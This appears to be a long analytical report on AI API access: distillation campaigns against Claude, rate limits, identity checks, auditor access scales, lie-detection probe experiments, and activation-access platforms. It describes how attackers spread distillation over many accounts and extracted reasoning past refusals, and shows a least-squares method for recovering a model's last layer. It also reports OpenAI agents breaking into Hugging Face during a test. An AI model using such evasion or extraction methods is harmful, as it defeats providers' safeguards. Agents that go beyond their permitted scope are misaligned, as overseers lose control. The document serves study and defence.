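Whether the conversation check applies depends on the model and, for some models, on the age of the account. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. Two customers who pay for the same model and know the same things about it may therefore have different affordances, as with OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

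These checks protect the reasoning but do much less to prevent invented replies. If a request contains no thinking blocks, the API has nothing to compare. Developers may also add another company's model's reply as ordinary text at the end of the conversation without invalidating Claude's earlier blocks. This is useful for products that combine several models, but it means the API still accepts replies Claude never wrote.

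### How OpenAI and Google compare

Like Anthropic, OpenAI offers fewer controls on newer models. Its support for parameters varies between models, so GPT-6.2 Astra may not accept every setting listed in OpenAI's API reference.

Google seems to have kept temperature and top_p for longer. TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions*, a guide to a third-party library, includes an example that sends both parameters to a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is weak evidence about Google's current settings, since the example is not Google's and the model is older than Gemini 4.

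### What developers and researchers lose

Developers have to rewrite code that relied on the old settings. A developer in the forum thread *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* listed custom sampling values among three things that break if somebody changes only the model's name.

Some of the replacements are also weaker. Asking for a tool call in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will make one. Structured outputs guarantee a format, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, organisations that manage their own encryption keys cannot use them with either model. Because they have neither prefills nor structured outputs, these organisations have to check the format in their own code.

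The conversation check affects products that edit history for good reasons, such as summarising old messages to save space or changing the available tools partway through. Anthropic offers substitutes for both, some still in testing. Developers can instead let the API drop the affected blocks, but the model may then produce many more tokens, which the customer pays for. Deleting a password or personal details from a conversation has a similar effect, because the developer should also remove all the reasoning that came after the deleted text.

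Researchers who can't set the temperature lose a way to vary their experiments, and may not notice. Anthropic's API returns an error if a request to Opus 4.7 sets a temperature of 0.5, but OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* says that OpenRouter ignores the setting and the request succeeds. Someone who compared three temperatures through OpenRouter would get three sets of answers produced in the same way, and might conclude that temperature makes no difference.

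Prefills also help researchers elicit a model's statements about itself. Anthropic kept them for its automated auditor, an AI model that tested Opus 4.6 in about 2,400 investigations, because they have "some modest additional value" for this purpose. It told the model that scored the results to discount most bad behaviour that followed a partial-turn prefill, since no customer could cause it through the public API. Outside researchers cannot run the same tests through that API, but they can apply for continued access to some retired Claude models. This may help them study how prefills worked in the past, but not how a current model would respond.

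## Query volume, accounts and verified users

A provider can limit how many queries each customer sends and reserve some models for customers it has checked, so two customers using the same model with the same settings can still have very different access. Query limits matter most to companies that copy closed models through distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). Developers often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but a rival can do the same without permission, from millions of text replies alone. Tamber and colleagues' cheap copies of embedding encoders were a small-scale example.

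### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests.

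Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that in some cases other firms had seen the same actors. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic used metadata to trace them to particular researchers. Metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its public product roadmap, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

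Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The largest was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. In an earlier letter to two US senators, Anthropic had put Alibaba's total at 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June, according to 蕃新聞's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Dividing the published totals by the number of accounts and days gives very different rates.

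| Company | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Alibaba, in the letter | 28.8 million | About 25,000 | 45 days | About 26 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

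Six requests a day is modest even for one person, and Moonshot's requests came from real people. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded its customers' questions to Claude without telling them, showed them Claude's replies and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Neither the volume nor the content of the requests would have made a single account look suspicious.

SenseTime obtained some of its training data without querying Claude, by buying transcripts from vendors who had recorded other people's conversations. No limit on SenseTime's own queries could have prevented this. In an attacker profile, those transcripts belong in K₀, the attacker's prior knowledge.

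### Other reports, and some doubts

OpenAI also told a US congressional committee in a February 2026 memo that DeepSeek was still distilling its models, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The memo said OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports attempts by companies and researchers around the world to copy Gemini.

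In September 2026, three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' AI development.

Most of the evidence for Anthropic's attributions is in its own logs, so outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic also competes with the companies it names and cites the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. The agencies' advisory lends the attributions some support, but some of its dates conflict. It says DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Sonnet 4.5's identifier carries the date 29 September 2025, and the advisory itself dates R1's release to early 2025. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI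 campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

It is even harder to tell how much the student models learned. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector. According to ASIS International, a memo by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that distilled products may appear to match the originals on select benchmarks. That leaves open how well they perform on other tasks. The published figures are fairly good evidence of large-scale copying, but they don't show how far behind the companies would be without it.

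### How harmless answers add up

A student model learns from a teacher model's answers just as a fine-tuned model learns from uploaded examples, through training that makes those answers more probable. One answer changes the student very little, but millions can teach it how the teacher writes code, uses tools or plans a long task, even if none of them contains anything dangerous.

Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A filter that checks each request separately would miss this pattern, just as filters that checked each training example separately missed the attacks on OpenAI's fine-tuning API.

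A teacher model can score responses as well as write them. DeepSeek had Claude score responses against a rubric, and a developer can use such scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distilling a frontier model could help a student model acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects.

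### What hidden reasoning protects

Many recent models write out their reasoning, r, before they give an answer, y. The probability of producing both from a prompt x is

P(r, y | x) = P(r | x) · P(y | x, r)

A developer who has both the reasoning, r, and the answer can train the student on each step. Without r, the developer sees only the answer, which many lines of reasoning can lead to. If the answer to a maths problem is 42, the student gets a number to imitate but not the working, which might have helped with other problems.

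Google and Anthropic therefore normally show users a summary of the reasoning. This makes copying less effective but does not prevent it, because a summary still contains some useful training data. Attackers have also tried to get the full reasoning. Google found a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that apparently aimed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning.

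Anthropic says Alibaba collected written-out reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and used it to train three generations of its Qwen models. Another company tested more than 12,000 requests for Claude's reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the company used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic has since tied reasoning blocks to the accounts that produced them.

### A query budget

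The cost of a campaign depends on the number of accounts a, the queries per account q, and the cost of one exchange c:

c = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000

total cost = a × q × c

In mid-2026 Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.8, and half that for requests sent in batches. If an exchange has 1,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, c is $0.055 without the batch discount. At that price, the 16 million exchanges reported in February would cost $880,000 and Alibaba's 151 million about $8.3 million. Long coding sessions would cost several times more per exchange. The attackers may have paid less, because resellers often use stolen cards and API keys.

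Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets a monthly spending cap and per-minute limits. On the Start tier, the cap restricts a long campaign much more than the per-minute limits do. An account can spend $500 a month, enough for about 9,100 of these exchanges. The limit of 400,000 output tokens a minute on Opus 4.x models allows 200 exchanges a minute, and an account running at that rate would reach the cap in about 45 minutes.

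On these assumptions, 1,760 Start accounts could produce 16 million exchanges in a month. One Scale account, capped at $200,000, could produce 3.6 million, more than the total Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February. So the companies probably didn't need 24,000 accounts for capacity alone. Spreading the work over many accounts made it less conspicuous and limited the damage when Anthropic banned some of them. New customers may start on an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which makes replacement accounts less useful at first.

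### Limits that follow the account

Rate limits apply to each organisation separately, so someone can get round them by using many accounts. Providers have to work out which accounts belong together. The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They also recommend watching for subscriptions whose usage looks too high for one person, because some companies share premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

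Anthropic also uses classifiers that decline certain requests. Its *Refusals and fallback* lists the refusal categories that the API reports, including "reasoning_extraction", for requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning, and "frontier_llm", for requests that could help build competing models. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for refusals in these two categories and in biology even if the model produces no output. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards.

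The charge for refused requests is unlikely to stop a company that is still testing what works. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens, so 12,000 refused requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $48. Honest developers can also be charged, since a prompt template that tells the model to fill in a scratchpad before answering may trigger a "reasoning_extraction" refusal, although Anthropic says it measures few false positives in the categories it bills.

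Some accounts serve thousands of people because they belong to platforms that build products on Claude or resell access to it. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let these platforms label each request with the customer it serves. Anthropic can then restrict one customer without cutting off the whole platform. According to Anthropic's documentation, the profile distinguishes between a person using the platform's product and a company buying resold access.

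Anthropic's *User Profiles* states that Anthropic does not verify the details a platform supplies. An honest platform can use profiles to isolate an abusive customer, but a dishonest reseller could invent false ones. Anthropic says that MiniMax ran its own reseller through a shell company. That reseller would have had little reason to report its owner.

### Models for verified organisations

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.2 only for organisations that had passed one of its verification programmes, such as the Cyber Verification Program. The two models have the same capabilities and prices, and Anthropic normally keeps data from both for 30 days. They presumably differ in their safeguards, since Anthropic's classifiers for general users can block even harmless security work.

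Suppose two security engineers have the same training, the same knowledge of Claude (K₀) and black-box access. One works for a verified company and can call Mythos as an oracle, while the other works alone and can call only Fable. A less skilled colleague at the verified company might also have access to Mythos. An attacker profile therefore needs to record which organisation's credentials the attacker holds.

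Some advanced research on toxins could lead to either medicines or weapons, and the technical questions are much the same in both cases. Anthropic concludes from its experience with biology that a classifier cannot reliably infer a user's intent. It therefore relies on identity, and considers programmes for trusted users the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities.

A customer's legal identity can also determine which providers will sell to it. 蕃新聞 reports that OpenAI and Google confirmed they serve Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which is legal under US export rules. Anthropic refuses to serve such subsidiaries.

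### The costs of checking identity

Anthropic can require identity checks when it detects signs of abuse, and it bans accounts that fail them. Some users objected when it introduced checks that asked for an identity document and camera access, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). Honest people can fail because of a badly lit photo or a damaged document. Anthropic allows several attempts and provides a contact form, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*, but these don't help someone who has no accepted document or doesn't want to share one.

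Mistaken bans are hard to count. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). These totals cover every kind of violation. For the earlier period, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* cites 52,000 appeals, of which 1,700 (3.3%) succeeded. This percentage doesn't measure how often bans were mistaken, because many wrongly banned users may never have appealed.

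The US agencies advise providers that suspect distillation to alter their responses subtly. A customer wrongly suspected could get worse answers and, unlike one who fails an identity check, would not know there was anything to appeal.

Attackers can also buy or steal identities. How much this weakens verification depends on how many they need. If a usable identity cost $20, an invented figure, and lasted for about 56 requests, as many as each of Moonshot's accounts relayed in ten days, it would add $0.36 to the cost of each request, over six times the estimated $0.055 for tokens. An account sending 860 requests a day would recover the $20 much faster but would be easier to notice. Identity checks and monitoring therefore work better together against distillation, because monitoring pushes attackers to use more accounts and identity checks make each account more expensive.

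The same $20 would hardly matter to someone who wanted help with one dangerous project. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave life-science researchers covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days and soon used subscriptions registered to new identities. Institutional verification is harder to evade than an identity document check. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the public. But anyone who steals a verified organisation's API key may get that organisation's access. Since November 2026, organisations have been able to limit this risk by blocking requests from unfamiliar IP addresses.

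## What auditors are given and what it lets them find

An AI audit is a structured check on whether a system, or the company that built it, meets some standard. The auditor might test whether a hiring model treats men and women alike, or whether a chatbot would help somebody build a weapon. Outside auditors may need affordances that a developer would never sell to ordinary customers. Withholding these affordances is also risky, because an auditor with too little access may miss a problem and wrongly report that the standard is met.

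### Three scales for the same job

Casper and colleagues devised their categories of access for auditors. They added two to the usual black-, grey- and white-box access: outside-the-box access (documents, data and code) and de facto white-box access (everything except copying the weights).

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* defines levels that combine access to the model, information about it and time to do the work. At Access Level 1, evaluators can query the model and read its written reasoning, receive basic facts such as the system prompt, and have at least 20 business days. Level 2 adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, log-probabilities, control over sampling, and details of how the company ran its own tests. Level 3 adds full access to activations, training with the evaluator's own loss function, the company's complete test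 reports and more time.

The third scheme comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes regular independent audits of the leading developers. The scheme's black-box, grey-box and white-box levels are cumulative, so a grey-box auditor can do everything a black-box auditor can. Outside-the-box access is separate from these three levels and includes custom fine-tuning.

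| What the auditor gets | Casper and colleagues | *Expanding External Access* | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and replies | Black-box | Black-box | Black-box |
| The model's raw written reasoning | Not listed | Black-box | Grey-box |
| Log-probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| A version without refusal training | Not listed | Black-box | Outside-the-box |
| Fine-tuning on the auditor's data | De facto white-box or white-box | Grey-box | Outside-the-box |
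| All activations | De facto white-box or white-box | White-box | White-box |

Stephen Casper co-wrote all three papers, so the disagreement over fine-tuning is not between separate groups of researchers. Brundage and colleagues' choice is defensible, because fine-tuning gives the auditor a different model from the one on sale, and a developer could offer fine-tuning alongside any level of access to the original. But another list in the same paper includes fine-tuning under "system access", next to sampling and activations. A reader told only that an auditor had grey-box access therefore doesn't know whether the auditor could fine-tune the model.

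In January 2026, few auditors ranked high on any of these scales. Brundage and colleagues report that outside auditors mostly had the same access as the public, and rarely if ever saw model internals or training data. Developers sometimes changed a model during a test, which invalidated the earlier results. Auditors also had little time. According to *Expanding External Access*, Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

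### Why queries miss things

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because a language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. An auditor who can only send queries has to guess which inputs matter, and may never find a backdoor that responds only to a secret trigger. Queries can prove that a fault exists but can't rule one out, however many good answers the model gives.

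They give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model panders to users who mention their politics. By querying the model, the auditor can compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, and perhaps find no difference. With access to activations, the model's internal values, the auditor can also train a classifier on them to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier fails, the model is much less likely to be treating the groups differently. This is better evidence than matching answers, although a classifier might also fail because it is too simple.

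An auditor who can only query a model through an API also may not know whether the model or a filter refused a dangerous request, and the difference matters if the filter later fails. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model's refusals normally hide.

While lobbying the EU over the draft AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim was also about source code, so even if it were right, it would not settle whether auditors need access to activations or the ability to fine-tune the model.

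Casper and colleagues describe what each kind of access makes possible, but they do not measure how much better an audit becomes.

### Measuring the value of access

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, did measure it, for three auditing tasks. In each task, they trained a small neural network, or probe, to do the auditor's job and varied three resources:

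- Access starts with the model's output alone, then adds logits or log-probabilities, and then hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.
- Data is the number of queries or transcripts available to the auditor.
- Compute is the number of parameters in the probe.

They ran each combination 64 times with different random seeds. If P(a, n, c) is the best score a probe reaches with access a, data n and compute c, an auditor can trade access for data whenever

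P(a₁, n₁, c) = P(a₂, n₂, c), with a₁ > a₂ and n₁ < n₂

A cleverer probe might do better with the same resources, so P is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve.

#### Fairness and substituted answers

The first task was to estimate a classifier's fairness gap:

gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

If a classifier approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with a wide range of gaps and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. With moderately large probes, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected because the gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor who can see enough of them has little reason to look inside the classifier.

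The second task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. A dishonest company might do this to make a biased model look fair. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 classifiers and picked substitute inputs that reversed the model's prediction but left its confidence about the same.

They scored this task by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen dishonest response higher than a randomly chosen honest one. If a probe scores two dishonest responses at 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest ones at 0.5 and 0.1, it orders three of the four dishonest-honest pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

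With only predictions as input, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.5, regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries. On average, adding the logit raised the AUROC by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it retained details that later layers had lost. With full access, the AUROC was therefore about 0.69, which is better than guessing, but an auditor using the probe would still make many mistakes. The test used real activations computed from the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues expect that a developer would find it harder to invent consistent activations for several layers than to change one answer, but they did not test this.

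#### Lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. In the main test, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the system prompt told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

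Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, though the gain depended on how many transcripts the auditor had. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less.

| | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that more data does not, on average, replace access. An auditor who cannot see inside the model but has 30 times as many transcripts scores 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of one who can. The best result needed both access and more data. When the auditor had 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

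The benefit of full access also varied across the four models. Using only the text of the replies, probes reached 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model. Full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral's model, so a regulator who set an access rule after testing Gemma might require too little access for Mistral's. On Mistral's model, unlike the others, more data could make up for the missing layers.

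These scores are for the kind of lie in the training data. Goyal and colleagues also tried the probes on three other kinds:

- a model denies that it knows the answer when a user states a harmful intention
- a model picks a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions
- a model claims the opposite of how it has described itself

With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. On the second kind of lie in the list, the probes for two models did no better than guessing, at 0.49 and 0.47.

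For probes with access to hidden layers, extra transcripts usually lowered the score on new kinds of lie, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average, probably because the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to deceive. On Llama, the score fell least for the third kind of lie, where the system prompt may also contain an instruction to lie. An auditor looking for new kinds of deception faces the same problem, so the score of 0.67 on unfamiliar lies is a better guide than 0.99 to what access to activations would add.

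*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* claims that the different aspects of access do not seem to be substitutable. Goyal and colleagues' results complicate this claim, because whether an auditor can substitute one resource for another depends on what they are looking for. In lie detection, data made up for most of what was missing, but in the second task no amount of data made up for seeing only predictions.

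The experiments varied only what the auditor could read. None of the probes could retrain a model or change its activations, and Goyal and colleagues leave access to weights and training data for later work. Their results therefore provide no evidence about the value of fine-tuning, the affordance that the three scales place at such different levels.

#### A hidden objective

In a 2025 auditing game, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had teams search a language model for a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to API access did not.

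This is direct evidence that access can determine whether an audit succeeds, but the successful team had both the weights and the training data, which Casper and colleagues call white-box and outside-the-box access, respectively. We can't tell from the comparison which of them mattered. If the data alone was enough, a developer could have made the discovery possible without giving anyone access to the model's activations.

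### Records without the model

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then invited outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour. The terms of that examination appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

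Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to examine, including which models took part and whether the agents had tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI had requested the question of whether the design of the test contributed to the behaviour. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and OpenAI's own investigation.

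Within those limits, the investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits, mostly because three people could not read that much text without help from AI agents.

The investigators could not query the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could query GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, but had to ask OpenAI for data on its systems. In the notation for attackers with oracles, they were A^Sol(records), which means they had extensive knowledge of the main model's behaviour but no oracle for it.

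The investigators could see raw reasoning but could not send queries, a combination that a cumulative scale cannot describe. Brundage and colleagues' scheme classes access to raw reasoning as grey-box access, which also includes the ability to send queries.

Records can show what agents did, in what order and for what stated reasons, and most of the seven questions were about these things. Records are weaker evidence about causes. METR concluded that the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. With access to the model, the investigators could have checked this by changing the test and running it again to see whether the behaviour went away. They could also have tested whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, a question that the agreement left out.

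Investigators who must ask for data also depend on what the company chooses to send. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided a much larger set for the third visit, and METR substantially revised its report. To check whether the new set was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor without direct access can make this kind of check only if it has two sets of records that should match.

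OpenAI could redact anything non-public from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admits that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings.

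### Secrecy, privacy and staff time

Companies have several reasons to limit what auditors see. Goyal and colleagues list the need to protect trade secrets and people's private information, which may appear in training data or user conversations. Privacy law restricts access to some datasets, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information, as Brundage and colleagues note. An auditor who works for several developers might carry know-how from one to another. Audits also take up employees' time and can delay a release. Casper and colleagues suggest that companies may also worry that a thorough audit would expose poor risk management and lead to bad publicity or lawsuits.

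Other industries have dealt with similar worries. Financial auditors see confidential accounts under contracts with penalties for leaks, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. AI developers could have auditors work on site, or split the work so that no auditor sees everything. Casper and colleagues argue that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly hire researchers from one another. This is a fair reply to the worry about know-how but a weaker one to the worry about privacy, because users lose some privacy when an auditor reads their conversations, even if nothing leaks.

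Technical protections are less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested secure hardware that lets each side hide its material from the other, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

Goyal and colleagues' experiment suggests that auditors could sometimes ask for less than a full record of a model's activations. For each layer, their lie-detection probe used only the average activations over the words of the reply, compressed to 256 numbers. A developer could compute those numbers for one layer, share them, and withhold the other activation data. The auditor would then have to trust that the developer had computed them correctly, and even limited activation data may help someone reconstruct the model's weights.

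### The EU code and the FRONTIER Act

The EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies to developers who choose to sign it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* explains that the code calls for signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. At least 20 business days counts as appropriate for most evaluations. For monitoring after release, evaluators should get the versions of the model with the fewest safety measures, along with the model's written reasoning. Evaluation teams should also receive the system prompt, training data and past test results where relevant.

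The code does not specify which affordances are appropriate. It refers to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods, which the paper matches to its three access levels. Under this matching, the minimum is Level 1, which does not include fine-tuning. The paper acknowledges that people may interpret the code differently and that following best practice may not always be enough to comply.

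A U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), would make access a legal duty. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and sets different duties for two groups of them, based on their finances over the previous three years.

| | Large developers | Very large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
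| Who checks them | An independent auditor, every year | Also a licensed verifier, reporting at least every six months |
| What they check | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | Whether the framework and its safeguards are adequate |
| Limits on access | The developer may restrict note-taking or require work on its premises | Security rules must be reasonable and narrowly tailored, and the verifier must report any material limit |

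Both groups would have to provide the materials, records, personnel and systems "reasonably necessary" for the work. Neither access provision mentions queries, activations, weights or fine-tuning. The "reasonably necessary" standard ties access to the purpose of the audit, which fits Goyal and colleagues' finding that different tasks need different resources. But verifiers and developers could disagree about what is necessary. A verifier looking for deception could cite those results to request access to a hidden layer, and the developer could reply that this access adds little to detecting unfamiliar lies.

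METR chose to disclose that it could not query the main model. Under the rule on reporting limits, a licensed verifier in the same position would have to disclose this. The verifier's report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. According to Goyal and colleagues, OpenAI did not have to report the July break-in to California under existing law, because the state's rules define a critical safety incident narrowly.

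The bill is not law. Members of both parties introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page (2026) showed no further action as of early September. If Congress passed it, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), and would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing them. Large developers would have to hire their first annual auditor within a year of the bill becoming law, or within 90 days of first qualifying as large, whichever is later.

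## Activation access as an attack surface

Developers worry that outsiders with access to a model's activations might copy the model or defeat its safeguards. Public research platforms already let outsiders read and change activations, but only in models whose weights anyone can download. These platforms show what kind of access a closed provider would have to offer and what a hostile customer could do with it.

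### How a request runs on the host

Northeastern University developed the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Researchers use it for free through NNsight, a Python library. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens to a request.

1. The researcher writes code that names points inside the model and says what to do at each.
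2. NNsight converts the code into an intervention graph, a list of operations and the connections between them, and sends it to NDIF.
3. NDIF's servers, which already have the model loaded, run the prompt and carry out the researcher's operations along the way.
4. NDIF returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

The graph connects to the model through getters, which read values, and setters, which write them. In one example, a researcher sets three neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 10 while it processes "The truth is the". The model then continues with a word like "lie" instead of "truth". This request saves only the output, so the researcher changes activations without reading any.

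NDIF lets many researchers share one loaded model, and each change applies only to the request that asked for it. The operations run next to the model, so the activations can stay on the server. For example, a researcher measuring how a change affects the gap between two logits can have NDIF compute the gap and return one number. Petals, an earlier system, sends the activations to the user's computer for editing and takes them back, which is slower and reveals more. Anthropic's internal tool, Garçon, runs whatever code the researcher supplies, so each user needs a separate copy of the model. A host can also check a graph of known operations more easily than arbitrary code before running it.

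### Which models the services cover

NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models such as Llama 3.1 405B and gpt-oss-20B, all with open weights. A hostile user gains little from attacking NDIF because they could download the same models.

Commercial services have been less stable. Goodfire, an interpretability company, offered an API called Ember for two Llama models. Ember used sparse autoencoders, which are separate models that break activations into recognisable "features", such as conciseness. Customers could read or adjust a feature's strength. In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice to *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* that it had deprecated its demo interface and API. Its later platform, described in *Build AI models the way you write software*, is for customers who want to examine their own models.

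Anthropic came closest to offering activation access for a closed model. In 2024 it invited developers to apply for a Beta Steering API, which let them adjust a subset of Claude's features. On the sign-up form, Anthropic described the API as experimental and warned that it might end at any time. As of late 2026, no company seems to offer the public this kind of access to a closed frontier model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could adopt their system and still keep model weights secret, but whether the weights stay secret depends on which values users can save.

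### Solving for the last layer

Attackers who see only a model's outputs can recover its last layer, W, up to an unknown matrix G. Reading the hidden vectors as well removes G. If the columns of H are hidden vectors and the columns of L are the matching logits, then L = W H. Once H contains as many independent vectors as the model is wide, least squares gives

W = L Hᵀ (H Hᵀ)⁻¹

Take a model of width 2 and a single token, whose row in W is (a, b). The attacker reads the hidden vectors (2, 1) and (1, 3) and sees logits of 3 and 4 for that token:

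2a + b = 3

a + 3b = 4

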